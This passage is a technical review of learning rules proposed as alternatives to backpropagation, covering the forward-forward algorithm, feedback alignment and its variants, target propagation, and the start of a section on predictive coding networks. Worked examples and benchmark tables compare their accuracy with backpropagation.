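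The forward-forward algorithm answers several of the objections to backpropagation. It needs no backward path with weights that match the forward ones. Each layer can learn as soon as it has computed its activities. The computation between layers doesn't have to be known either. Hinton points out that learning still works with a black box inserted between two layers, even one that acts at random.

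The objection about phases remains, because a brain would have to raise goodness at some times and lower it at others. Hinton suggested that the negative passes might happen during sleep. In a small test, he trained a network to predict the next character in Aesop's fables and let it generate its own negative data. Alternating the positive and negative updates worked almost as well as combining them, but the network switched between them after every 22,320 predictions, a much shorter cycle than a day of waking and a night of sleep.

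### Why activity is normalised between layers

If the first layer passed on its activity vector unchanged, the second layer could separate positive from negative data by the vector's length alone, without learning any new features. Hinton therefore divided each layer's activity vector by its length before passing it on.

In the example, the length is √5 = 2.236, so the next layer receives (0.447, 0.894). Activities of (2, 4) have a goodness of 20 but normalise to the same two numbers, so the next layer receives the relative activities but not the goodness.

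Normalisation also lets all the layers learn at once from the same example. With full connections between layers, an update multiplies all of a layer's activities for that example by the same factor. Dividing by the length cancels this factor, so the next layer's input stays the same. The update does change the layer's output for other examples, which matters for one explanation of the algorithm's weaknesses.

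Hinton chose the sum of squares partly because it has simple derivatives. In *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective*, Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026) worked out when it is the best possible score. This is the case if the total inputs to a layer's units follow independent normal distributions centered on zero, with the same spread for every unit, and positive data differ from negative data only in having a larger spread. The sum of squares then contains all the information needed to tell the two kinds of data apart. In the networks they trained, this condition barely held. Goodness was at most about 1.2 times as high for positive data as for negative data, and the two differed mainly in how the units' inputs varied together.

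They also found that dividing by the length shrinks the signal to each later unit as layers get wider, because the average squared activity in a layer of d units becomes 1/d. Dividing by the root mean square instead, which turns (1, 2) into (0.63, 1.26), hides the score equally well and avoids the shrinkage.

### From 59% to 91% on CIFAR-10

On MNIST, Hinton's labelled version reached an error rate of 1.36% after 60 passes through the training images. Backpropagation gets similar results on a comparable network in about 20 passes. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) reports that on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, forward-forward learning matched backpropagation's accuracy but took about 90 passes instead of 16.

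Hinton's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59%, against 63% for backpropagation on a similar network. Neither network was convolutional, which explains most of the gap between 59% and the 90% or more that modern networks reach. To get 59%, Hinton also modified the algorithm. He reversed the sign of the goodness, so that positive data produced low activity. With the usual sign, the best result was 56%. He also let each layer receive input from the layer above over several time steps, because in the basic version what a later layer learns cannot affect an earlier one.

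Later researchers moved to convolutional networks and gave each layer a more informative task. As Hinton noted, telling positive from negative data supplies only one bit of information per example. In the newer variants, each layer has to pick the right class instead, and negative data are no longer needed.

CwComp (2024), the first of these variants to do well, divided each layer's channels into groups, one for each class. A channel is the map of responses that one learned filter produces across the image. CwComp used the average squared activity of each group as the goodness of its class, and reached 78.1% on CIFAR-10. DeeperForward (2025) used plain averages instead of squares and reached 88.7% with a much deeper network. Fixed groups waste capacity because every class gets the same number of channels and no two classes can share one. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable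 Channel–Class Assignment* (Ghader, Kheradpisheh and colleagues, 2026) let each layer learn how much each channel should count towards each class, and reached 89.4%.

Fixed groups also need more channels as the number of classes grows, which is impractical for ImageNet. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (ASGE; Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) avoids this by computing goodness separately for patches of each channel. A fixed random matrix then converts the patch scores into one score per class. ASGE reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a convolutional network, the original algorithm became less accurate from layer to layer, but with ASGE accuracy rose from the second layer to the seventh.

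Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, added information about combinations of channels by letting each layer learn which mixtures of channels to square. Suppose two channels each respond once, with strength 1, somewhere in an image. Squared separately, each channel has a total of 1 whether they respond at the same position or at different ones. If the layer adds the two channels before squaring, the total is 4 when they respond at the same position and 2 when they don't.

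Chen (2026) reports the highest CIFAR-10 figure, 91.8%, in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*. Chen's method, DTG-FF, extends patch-based goodness with a learned scale factor for each layer and combines the predictions of several layers.

The changes behind these gains have made the algorithm more like ordinary machine learning. Training a layer to compute class scores by following the gradient of its classification error is close to the older method of local losses, which Lv and colleagues regard as layer-by-layer backpropagation. The weight transport problem also returns on a small scale, because in ASGE the error in the class scores reaches the channels through an exact copy of the random matrix that produced those scores. Jiang and colleagues train the corresponding matrix, so the copy would have to change with it. Chen calls DTG-FF biologically motivated rather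 than strictly plausible.

### Larger images and more classes

The gap between forward-forward learning and backpropagation is small on CIFAR-10 and usually grows on harder datasets. Each cell in the table gives the forward-forward figure first, then the backpropagation figure from the same paper. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Paper | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet |
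|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, 8-layer network | 90.5% / 91.7% | 65.3% / 69.1% | – | – | 23.0% / 46.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | – | 70.8% / 70.2% | 50.3% / 54.2% | 73.0% / 87.6% | – |
| Ghader and colleagues | 89.4% / – | 63.5% / – | 49.9% / 61.8% | – | – |
| Chen, trained final classifier | 91.3% / 93.7% | 67.3% / 73.2% | 48.2% / – | 49.4% / – | – |

Gong and colleagues were the first to train a forward-forward network on the full ImageNet dataset. Their eight-layer network trailed backpropagation by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on CIFAR-100, but reached only half of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. An 11-layer version reached 26.2% on ImageNet. Their best result came from a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer design, with four times the usual number of channels. It reached 51.6% top-1 and 75.2% top-5 accuracy. With backpropagation, a ResNet-18 of normal width reaches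 about 70% top-1. The later variants in the table have no results on full ImageNet.

Jiang and colleagues' network slightly beat backpropagation on CIFAR-100, probably because the baseline was weak. Chen trained a similar eight-layer network with backpropagation and got 73.2%, 2.4 points above the forward-forward result.

### Chen's audit

Chen built DTG-FF mainly to find out how far forward-forward learning can scale, reasoning that a weak network would reveal little about the algorithm's limits. Chen mainly compared it with a backpropagation network that had the same layers and training schedule, and also had a classifier on every layer, but let gradients flow between layers. DTG-FF trailed this network by 2.40 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.93 on CIFAR-100. A repeat with a different random seed gave gaps of 2.45 and 5.85 points. An ordinary backpropagation network with a single classifier did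 better than both on CIFAR-10, at 94.8%.

These gaps are for the version of DTG-FF with a trained final classifier, which reached 91.3% on CIFAR-10. The headline figure of 91.8% comes from adding up the layers' own class scores instead, which narrows the gap to 1.94 points. Comparing the matched networks can't show how much of the gap comes from blocking gradients between layers, because DTG-FF also uses a different local loss and fixed random matrices in place of trained classifiers.

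Chen also tested artificial tasks, in which a random "teacher" network assigned the labels. DTG-FF was 0.2 points behind matched backpropagation with 5 classes and 2.0 points ahead with 50. On photographs, it fell further behind as classes were added, from 2.4 points with 10 classes to 5.9 with 100. Chen's explanation is that adding classes to an artificial task only adds outputs, while adding classes of photographs also requires finer distinctions.

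CIFAR-100 allows a partial check of this explanation, because its 100 classes also form 20 broader groups. On the same images, the gap was 11.4 points for the 100 classes and 8.0 for the 20 groups. This fits the explanation but only weakly supports it, because both gaps were measured after just 50 passes through the data. By 400 passes, the gap for the 100 classes had shrunk by 5.4 points, which is more than the 3.4-point difference between the two gaps.

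Chen's accuracies are also somewhat optimistic, because Chen repeatedly measured accuracy on the test images during training and reported the best result. Chen did the same for the backpropagation networks, so the gaps between them and the forward-forward networks should be less affected. But Gong and colleagues chose their final networks using separate validation images, so DTG-FF's lead of about one point over ASGE may be partly due to this difference in method.

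On ImageNet-100, DTG-FF reached 49.4%. Chen describes this as a limit that did not show up on smaller images, and compares it with 75.6% for a larger network that learned its features by backpropagation without labels. Jiang and colleagues reached 73.0% with a different forward-forward method, so the low figure is a limit of DTG-FF rather than of forward-forward learning in general. Their backpropagation network reached 87.6%, nearly 15 points higher.

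### Why backpropagation is still ahead

Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, propose two reasons for the gap. One is that all the layers learn at the same time. Each update to an early layer changes the inputs to the later ones, so the later layers have to keep adjusting. In a toy model, the average loss fell quickly and then levelled off above its minimum. They also derived an upper limit on this leftover error, but acknowledge that an upper limit does not prove the error is unavoidable.

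The other reason is that representations may collapse with depth. As different inputs pass through more layers, their activity patterns become more alike. The gradient of goodness then points in nearly the same direction for every input, and additional layers learn little new. Under backpropagation, two inputs with similar activity in one layer still produce different error signals there if their outputs need different corrections. The proof of collapse assumes that the weights of each layer are independent random draws from the same distribution, which describes an untrained network better than a trained one.

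The most direct evidence comes from a CIFAR-10 experiment in which Wu and colleagues divided a 12-layer convolutional network into blocks and let gradients flow within each block but not between them.

| Blocks | Layers per block | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 53.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 58.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 67.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 72.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 76.2% |
| 1 | 12 | 78.7% |
| Ordinary backpropagation | – | 85.7% |

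Training all 12 layers as a single block, with gradients flowing through all of them, recovered 26 of the 33 points between strictly layer-local learning and backpropagation. Since no gradients are blocked in this setup, the remaining 7 points probably come from the goodness loss, which is a poorer guide to the task than an ordinary classification loss.

Another of their comparisons suggests that the loss matters much more than this. On deeper networks, backpropagation reached 95–96% on CIFAR-10 and the goodness-based variants only 31–42%. Methods that train a classifier in each layer or block also block gradients, but they trailed backpropagation by just 5 to 8 points. Blocked gradients therefore reduce accuracy most when the local task is uninformative. The goodness-based scores are also suspiciously low, since they are below the 59% that Hinton got from a simpler network, and one of the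 tested variants, self-contrastive forward-forward, has a published score of 80.8% on a different network.

ASGE and DTG-FF both reach about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without passing gradients between convolutional layers, which is harder for the theory to explain. These results do not contradict it outright because, as Wu and colleagues note, a goodness function that depends on the label can keep more variety in its gradients than a plain sum of squares. This means the collapse they describe applies mainly to the original algorithm and its close relatives.

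Other researchers have found defects in forward-forward training, but repairing them did little for accuracy. In some variants, each layer's loss includes the goodness of the layers before it. Yousefiramandi (2026), in *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks*, proved that later layers in these variants almost stop learning once the earlier ones have separated the data. With that paper's settings, if the earlier layers give the right label a lead of 2 in goodness, a later layer that does not yet favour either the right or the wrong label keeps less than 1% of its gradient. Repairs made the deepest layer of one network 45 times better at separating right labels from wrong ones, but the main repairs changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Changing the network's design or the random cropping and recolouring of training images shifted accuracy by 6 to 60 points.

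Giannitrapani and Frezza studied a different defect, which affects variants whose loss depends only on the difference between positive and negative goodness. Doubling a layer's weights quadruples this difference, so the layer can reduce its loss without learning anything. On one dataset, goodness typically grew 133-fold in ten passes through the data. Hinton's threshold held the growth to a factor of 1.4 but did not improve accuracy. A goodness measure unaffected by the size of the weights closed 16–61% of the accuracy gap to backpropagation, although only in small networks with 300 training images per class.

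Wu and colleagues tried their own fix for the lack of variety in the gradients, spreading each weight update evenly over all its possible directions while keeping its overall size the same. In a three-layer network, this raised forward-forward accuracy from 47.4% to 57.7% and reduced the gap to backpropagation from 30 points to 21. The lack of variety is therefore a cause of the gap, but most of the gap remained after the fix.

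The results of Jiang and colleagues on ImageNet-100 allow a rough division of the gap in a much stronger network. They started with a 16-layer network that scored each channel separately, and improved it in steps:

| Change | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each channel | 64.9% | – |
| Combinations of channels and finer patches | 71.6% | 6.7 points |
| A learned correction between groups of layers | 73.0% | 1.4 points |
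| Gradients within blocks of four layers | 84.0% | 11.0 points |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 87.6% | 3.6 points |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to goodness measures that discard information, and the better measure did help. But letting gradients cross just a few layers helped more, which supports Wu and colleagues' emphasis on locality. On Tiny ImageNet, the same four-layer blocks matched backpropagation, at 54.5% against 54.2%. Two-layer blocks gave no improvement there, although they added 5 points on ImageNet-100.

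## Feedback alignment

Feedback alignment works like backpropagation, except that errors return through fixed random weights instead of copies of the forward weights. Every hidden layer still learns from the error at the output, unlike layers in the forward-forward algorithm, and no connection needs information about another's strength. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) showed that the method can train small networks about as well as backpropagation. It works because the forward weights adapt during training until the random feedback becomes useful.

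### The update

Backpropagation finds a hidden unit's error by multiplying each error δₖ from the next layer by the forward weight wₖᵢ. Feedback alignment replaces that weight with a random number bᵢₖ that never changes:

δᵢ = f′(zᵢ) × Σₖ bᵢₖ δₖ

Everything else stays the same, including the updates to the output layer, whose errors don't have to travel back through anything.

In a deep network, these errors still pass back one layer at a time. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, removed this relay. In direct feedback alignment (DFA), each hidden layer has its own random matrix and receives the output error straight from the output:

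δᵢ = f′(zᵢ) × Σₒ bᵢₒ eₒ

Here eₒ is the error of output unit o. With only one hidden layer, the two methods are identical.

Both methods solve the weight transport problem. DFA also relaxes update locking, since a layer has to wait for the output error but not for the layers above it to compute their errors. Neither rule is strictly local to each connection, because each unit needs its own teaching signal from outside. The slope f′ is less of a problem because it depends only on the unit's own activity, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that rough approximations of it worked nearly as well.

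They also addressed the objection about phases by building a network whose forward and backward signals ran at the same time, without pauses. It had three hidden layers of 1,500 units that fired at random, and it reached a 1.8% error rate on MNIST. The error signals changed only the weights, not the forward activity. The paper suggests that separate parts of a neuron or separate types of synapse could keep error signals and forward activity apart in the brain, but leaves the question open.

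### Feedback with the wrong sign

Suppose the two-weight network has a feedback weight of −0.3, which has the wrong sign because the true backward weight is 0.8. The output error of −0.6 reaches the hidden unit as −0.6 × −0.3 = +0.18, instead of the −0.48 that backpropagation would deliver. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.482 when it should rise.

The rest of the path follows from a short calculation. Let b be the feedback weight and e the target minus the output. Each update then makes these changes:

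- Δw₁ = ηbe
- Δw₂ = ηw₁e

The change in w₂ is w₁/b times the change in w₁, so for very small steps w₂ − w₁²/(2b) stays constant. It starts at 0.8 + 0.25/0.6 = 1.217, which gives w₂ = 1.217 − w₁²/0.6. The table shows w₁ decreasing along this curve.

| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| w₁ reaches zero | 0.00 | 1.22 | 0.00 |
| Lowest output | −0.49 | 0.81 | −0.40 |
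| w₂ reaches zero | −0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| End | −1.12 | −0.89 | 1.00 |

At first, learning raises the loss from 0.18 to 0.98 as the output falls to −0.40. Meanwhile, w₁ takes on the sign of the feedback weight, which makes the hidden activity negative. The update for w₂ is the error times that activity, so w₂ starts to fall and eventually becomes negative too. Once w₂ has the same sign as the feedback weight, the changes to w₁ reduce the error.

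The feedback weight is still −0.3 while w₂ ends at −0.89, so the two match only in sign. From the same start, backpropagation ends with weights near 0.91 and 1.10. Both have the opposite sign from feedback alignment's weights, but they give the same output.

*Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2023) derives a conservation law that links changes in the weights to continued alignment with the gradient. The constant quantity above gives a conservation law for the smallest possible case.

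The network can also reach the target without any alignment. If the weights start at 1 and 0.6, training with the same feedback of −0.3 brings them to about 0.74 and 1.34. The first weight moves in the wrong direction the whole time, and the second grows enough to make up for it. A falling error therefore doesn't prove that the feedback is improving the hidden layer's weights.

### Alignment in larger networks

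With one hidden unit, the random feedback signal points either in the same direction as backpropagation's or in the opposite direction. With many units, about half of the signs are right by chance, so the signal starts at roughly 90° to backpropagation's. A signal at any angle below 90° reduces the error if the steps are small enough. Lillicrap and colleagues express this condition as eᵀWBe > 0 on average, where e is the vector of output errors, W the forward matrix and B the feedback matrix. In the two-weight network, WB starts at 0.8 × −0.3 = −0.24 and ends at +0.27.

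They measured the angle in a small linear network with 20 hidden units. It started near 90°, soon shrank, and never reached zero, yet the loss fell as fast as with backpropagation. To show the mechanism, they then trained another network one layer at a time, first the first layer, then the second, then the first again, keeping the other layer frozen each time. The first layer learned effectively only in the last stage, after information about the feedback weights had passed through it into the second layer.

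On MNIST, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1%, against 2.4% for backpropagation. This small lead means little, because the experimenters chose the size of the feedback weights by hand and ended training when backpropagation began to overfit. A more informative result is that feedback alignment still reached 2.4% after they removed half of the forward and feedback connections at random, so the method doesn't need every forward connection to have a backward partner.

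Nøkland proved that if the direction of the teaching signal for each training example stays constant, the weight updates in a network with several nonlinear layers include a component that aligns the forward weights with the feedback. The proof does not guarantee that the error will fall. The assumption of a constant direction is reasonable for classification, because when targets are 0 or 1 and outputs lie in between, each output's error for a given example keeps the same sign throughout training.

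One of Nøkland's experiments resembles the two-weight example. A network trained on MNIST with its first hidden layer frozen at random values reached a training error of about 5%. When DFA was then used to train the first layer, the error rose before falling to zero after about 50 passes through the data. With backpropagation, the error reached zero in about the same time without rising first.

*Align, then memorise* (2021), by Maria Refinetti and colleagues, developed a theory of this order of events. It showed that shallow networks learn in two phases. The weights first change so that the approximate gradient lines up with the true one, and the network then fits the training data. The paper also tried to explain why DFA can train transformers, the architecture behind large language models, but fails on convolutional networks.

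### Convolutional networks and ImageNet

Because a convolutional layer reuses the same filter at every position in an image, its full weight matrix repeats the same few numbers. A random feedback matrix lacks this repetition, so the filter cannot align with it at every position. *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* (Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation and credits it to Refinetti and colleagues.

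The problem gets worse with depth. Caillon and colleagues measured 69.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small convolutional network trained with DFA, and 74.7% with backpropagation. On VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, DFA reached 1% on CIFAR-100, the same as random guessing.

The best-known evidence against these methods comes from Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, who tested feedback alignment and target propagation on harder datasets in 2018. Both methods failed on ImageNet, and for years this result was the standard reason to doubt that biologically motivated rules could scale. The result applies to the versions available at the time, and most later work has tried to improve the feedback.

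### Learning the backward weights

The smallest fix is to give each backward weight the same sign as the corresponding forward weight, but not the same size. In the two-weight network, the feedback could be +0.3 or +1, and w₁ would move in the right direction from the first step. In 2016, Qianli Liao and colleagues found that several asymmetric versions of backpropagation still learn. Two years later, Will Xiao and colleagues reported that methods of this kind can scale to large datasets. Sign-symmetric feedback still requires the sign of each forward weight. This would be easier to supply in a brain whose synapses cannot switch between excitation and inhibition, because the signs would need to be matched only once.

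Kolen-Pollack learning, which John Kolen and Jordan Pollack proposed in 1994, makes the backward weights converge on the forward ones. It takes Zipser and Rumelhart's scheme, in which both weights of a pair change by the same amount, and adds a small decay to both. The shared change does not affect the difference between the two weights, and the decay shrinks that difference. If the weights start at 0.8 and −0.3, a decay of 1% per step reduces the difference from 1.1 to 0.40 after 100 steps and 0.007 after 500. Each weight can be updated without using the other's value, because the shared change depends only on the activity and the error of the two units they connect.

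A weight mirror gets the same information from noise. The hidden unit sends random activity forward, and the feedback connection changes in proportion to the product of that activity and the resulting output. If the activity is +1 or −1 at random and w₂ is 0.8, the output is +0.8 or −0.8, and the product is 0.8 either way. The average product gives the feedback connection the forward weight. Mohamed Akrout and colleagues introduced the method in 2019. It avoids weight transport but adds a phase in which the network processes noise instead of real input.

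Caillon and colleagues report that weight mirrors can come close to backpropagation's accuracy. This is unsurprising, because a network whose backward weights have converged on its forward weights is running backpropagation. These two methods are best seen as ways for a brain to acquire the backward weights that backpropagation needs.

DFA is harder to repair in this way because its feedback skips layers, so no single forward matrix matches it. Direct Kolen-Pollack learning updates the feedback matrices using each layer's activity and the output error. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method raised DFA's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48.0% to 58.0% in AlexNet, an eight-layer network. In a much deeper network, it lowered DFA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.6% to 51.0%.

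### Target propagation

Target propagation sends a target activity back to each layer instead of an error. Each layer has a learned backward function that approximately inverts the layer above it. In the two-weight network, the second connection multiplies by 0.8, so its exact inverse multiplies by 1.25 and turns an output target of 1 into a hidden target of 1.25. The first weight can then learn from the gap between this target and the hidden activity of 0.5.

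The trouble starts when the inverse is inexact. Suppose the learned inverse multiplies by 1, and the hidden activity is already 1.25, which gives the correct output of 1. The hidden target is then 1, and learning pulls the network away from the right answer. Difference target propagation, which Dong-Hyun Lee and colleagues proposed, corrects for this error:

hidden target = hidden activity + inverse(output target) − inverse(output)

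In the example, this gives 1.25 + 1 − 1 = 1.25, and nothing changes. The correction makes the method less biologically plausible because, as Lv, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dendritic Localized Learning*, the upper layer must send down two different values at different times. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network reached 50.9% accuracy with difference target propagation and 75.1% with backpropagation.

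### Dendritic localized learning

Lv and colleagues base their main proposal on pyramidal neurons, which make up most of the cortex. In their model neuron, the basal dendrite receives input from the layer below, the apical dendrite receives the value that the layer above predicts, and the cell body computes the difference between the two, which serves as the neuron's error. This error arrives through backward weights that are separate from the forward weights and change during training.

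On CIFAR-10, the method reached 70.9% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for feedback alignment and 75.1% for backpropagation. The gap to backpropagation was similar on CIFAR-100, where the method reached 38.6% and backpropagation reached 44.5%. Both did poorly on Tiny ImageNet, where the method reached 17.1% and backpropagation reached 21.4%.

Learned feedback explains little of the method's lead over feedback alignment. Freezing the backward weights at random values lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 70.9% to 69.9%. With frozen weights, the method's equations are essentially those of feedback alignment, yet it still scored about ten points above the feedback alignment baseline of 59.6%, which suggests that the baseline was poorly tuned. The same baseline figure appears in the 2024 comparison by Lv, Gu and colleagues, which therefore probably understates what feedback alignment can do.

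The backward weights don't learn to match the forward ones either. The update rule reduces the error arriving at the hidden unit, most simply by shrinking the backward weight. In the two-weight network, a backward weight of −0.3 would move towards zero and never become positive. Training the backward weights did help in recurrent networks, which process sequences. A network that predicted the next character in the Harry Potter books reached 33.7% accuracy with trained backward weights and failed to learn with frozen ones. Backpropagation reached 51.9%.

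The paper classifies the method as having no separate learning phases, on the assumption that a neuron can hold its input and its expected value in different places. But the algorithm that produced the results computes a full forward pass and then works backward from the output.

### Nonlinear direct feedback alignment

Lin and colleagues argue that learning better feedback matrices can't fully fix DFA. A hidden unit's effect on the output depends on the current input, which determines the slopes of all the later nonlinearities. Backpropagation accounts for this dependence, but DFA applies the same feedback matrix to every input.

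Their method, from October 2026, attaches a small two-layer network to each point in the main network that needs feedback. This helper network learns to predict the correct label from the activity at that point. Its slopes then replace the random matrix:

1. The main network runs forward and produces an output error.
2. Each helper network computes how its own prediction would change with the activity it receives.
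3. The method multiplies these slopes by the main network's output error to get the error for that layer.

The helpers resemble the classifiers used in local losses, but each layer learns from the whole network's error instead of its own classifier's error. The method is less biologically plausible than DFA because computing the slopes of a two-layer helper requires exact copies of its weights, so each helper has its own weight transport problem.

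The method reached much higher accuracy than plain direct feedback alignment (DFA) on ImageNet. ResNet-32 is a 32-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections, and ViT-Tiny is a small transformer for images.

| ImageNet accuracy | ResNet-32 | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 69.22% | 73.58% |
| Nonlinear DFA | 61.28% | 66.27% |
| Plain DFA | 44.20% | 0.72% |

However, both DFA methods used ordinary gradients for most of the training. Lin and colleagues divided each network into three modules and let gradients flow normally inside them. Only the first two modules relied on DFA's feedback, because the last contains the output. These figures therefore show that a network can train without passing gradients across two internal boundaries, but not that it can learn layer by layer.

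The CIFAR experiments used finer divisions and had weaker results. The finest division of ResNet-32 had 16 modules, one for the first layer and one for each of the 15 blocks. The paper calls this layer-wise, although each block contains more than one layer.

| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 92.2% | 68.0% |
| Nonlinear DFA, 4 modules | 85.4% | 55.4% |
| Nonlinear DFA, 16 modules | 81.5% | 50.5% |
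| Plain DFA, 4 modules | 72.7% | 27.2% |
| Plain DFA, 16 modules | 60.6% | 15.2% |

The transformer was more sensitive to how it was divided into modules. With 5 modules, it reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to backpropagation's 92.3%, but with 13 it fell to 77.9%. Plain DFA stayed below 30% in both cases.

Training the helpers seems to matter more than making them nonlinear. On CIFAR-100 with four modules, accuracy was 40.1% with fixed random nonlinear helpers, 55.4% with trained nonlinear helpers, and 46.6% with trained linear helpers that had the same number of parameters. Larger helpers improved accuracy further, but a helper as deep as the layers it stands in for saves little work compared with backpropagation.

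### Feedback learned from small disturbances

GrAPE, a method from Caillon and colleagues, keeps DFA's matrices but trains them to follow the true slopes. It slightly disturbs a layer's activity in a random direction and measures how the output changes. In the two-weight network, raising the hidden activity by 0.01 raises the output by 0.008, so the correct backward weight is their ratio, 0.8.

In a wide layer, one disturbance changes all the units at once, so it gives only a rough estimate of their separate effects. The paper proves that the estimate points in the right direction on average, but the guarantee is weak. For a layer of 1,000 units, the guaranteed average cosine between the estimate and the true slopes is at most about 0.025, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. GrAPE therefore averages over many examples and adjusts the feedback matrix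 gradually.

This was not enough in deep networks, so the experimenters added a "calibration" step, in which the network learns from a single batch of images by ordinary backpropagation once per pass through the data. The table gives results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and for the deeper ResNet-56 on Tiny ImageNet.

| Method | ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| DFA | 20.9% | 15.3% |
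| GrAPE | 24.3% | 20.2% |
| DFA with calibration | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| GrAPE with calibration | 64.8% | 51.7% |
| Backpropagation | 68.7% | 56.9% |

On CIFAR-100, calibration used about one batch in 195, yet it raised GrAPE's accuracy by 40 points. Caillon and colleagues suggest that calibration counteracts noise in the estimated slopes. This can't be the whole explanation, because plain DFA estimates no slopes and still gained 39 points from calibration. Most of calibrated GrAPE's improvement over plain DFA comes from occasional backpropagation. The researchers explicitly set biological plausibility aside, and GrAPE with calibration is better evidence about parallel training than about brains.

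*Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath, 2026) addresses another obstacle, rank collapse, in which signals that should vary in many independent directions end up varying in only a few.

### Accuracy and gradient cosine as measures

Most papers on feedback alignment support their claims with accuracy and the average cosine between the method's learning signal and the true gradient. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (Hao, Wan and Zhai, June 2026) showed that both measures can look good when the hidden layers have learned nothing useful.

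One experiment compared a small network of fully connected blocks, trained on CIFAR-10, with a copy whose blocks stayed frozen at random values. In the copy, only the first and last layers and the normalisation learned.

| Training of the blocks | Accuracy | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 60.7% | about 1 |
| None (frozen) | 34.9% | – |
| Feedback alignment | 34.5% | 0.48 |
| DFA | 29.7% | 0.19 |

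Feedback alignment did no better than leaving the blocks untrained, and DFA did worse. As in the two-weight network that reached its target with misaligned feedback, another layer did the useful learning. In a small image transformer, the version with frozen blocks reached 57.0%, compared with 16.3% for feedback alignment and 25.6% for DFA.

An average cosine can hide large differences between layers. In a four-block network trained with feedback alignment, the cosine averaged 0.23 but was 0.95 in the last block and 0.01 in the first. The cosine can also become unreliable when the true gradient is very small. Under DFA, the activity passing between blocks grew about a million-fold during training. A final normalisation step cancelled this growth in the output, which shrank the last block's true gradient correspondingly. The gradient's length fell below the minimum the software would divide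 by, so the reported cosine no longer measured direction.

Even a valid cosine with the gradient was a poor guide to accuracy. Hao and colleagues built two artificial learning signals for comparison and limited the growth of activity in all the networks. The signal with a cosine of 0.68 in the deep layers gave 36.0% accuracy, while the one with a cosine of only 0.32 gave 45.3%. A signal can agree with the gradient at each step without producing useful learning over many steps.

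They recommend three checks:

- Activity should not grow more than 50-fold from one block to the next.
- The true gradient should be well above the software's numerical floor.
- The trained network should beat its frozen copy by at least two percentage points.

The last check is informative only if backpropagation passes it. The results come from small networks that all used the same learning rate, so better tuning might have helped feedback alignment. They don't show that the method always fails, and DFA does much better on CIFAR-10 in small convolutional networks.

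Comparing against a frozen copy matters most for large networks divided into a few modules. Plain DFA's 44.2% on ImageNet could come largely from the last module, which learned with ordinary gradients, and Lin and colleagues' main results include no frozen baseline to rule this out. Their nonlinear version scored 17 points higher with the same division into modules. The last module learned from ordinary gradients in both cases, so most of that gain probably reflects better learning in the first two.

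## Predictive coding networks

A predictive coding network learns in two steps. The activities of its units first settle at values that balance the input against the target, and each weight then changes to reduce the mismatch that remains at its own connection. As in feedback alignment, backward connections bring information about the target to the hidden layers, but here separate error neurons hold the errors, and these errors change the activities themselves. The method performs about as well as backpropagation in networks of about five layers, but its standard form does much worse in deeper ones. Most of the recent research on predictive coding networks is aimed at explaining or fixing this problem.

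### Three uses of the name

The name "predictive coding" comes from neuroscience. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) traces the idea from a theory of the retina to a general principle of how the brain processes information. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard gave the theory of the cortex its best-known form in 1999. In their model of vision, which learns from images alone, each area predicts the activity of the area below it, one step closer to the eye. Backward connections carry the predictions down, and forward connections carry up only the errors, the part of the activity that the prediction missed.

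In 2017, James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz adapted this model to train networks on labelled examples. In their supervised version, each layer predicts the next one, from the image towards the label. This reverses the direction of prediction in Rao and Ballard's model and puts the label where the image was. Evidence that the cortex predicts its sensory input therefore gives only indirect support to the supervised network, which is the one researchers compare with backpropagation. Some newer designs combine the two directions. *Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) describes one in which every layer receives predictions from both sides.

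Contrastive predictive coding, which Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a different method with a similar name. It uses ordinary backpropagation to train a network, without labels, to pick the true continuation of a recording or an image from among false ones. The local learning rule CLAPP is related to this method, not to predictive coding networks.

### Energy, settling and learning

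Let hₗ be the activity of layer l, Wₗ the weights leading into it and f the nonlinearity. The layer before it predicts that hₗ will be f(Wₗhₗ₋₁), and the prediction error is the difference:

εₗ = hₗ − f(Wₗhₗ₋₁)

The energy of the network is half the sum of all the squared errors:

E = ½ Σₗ ‖εₗ‖²

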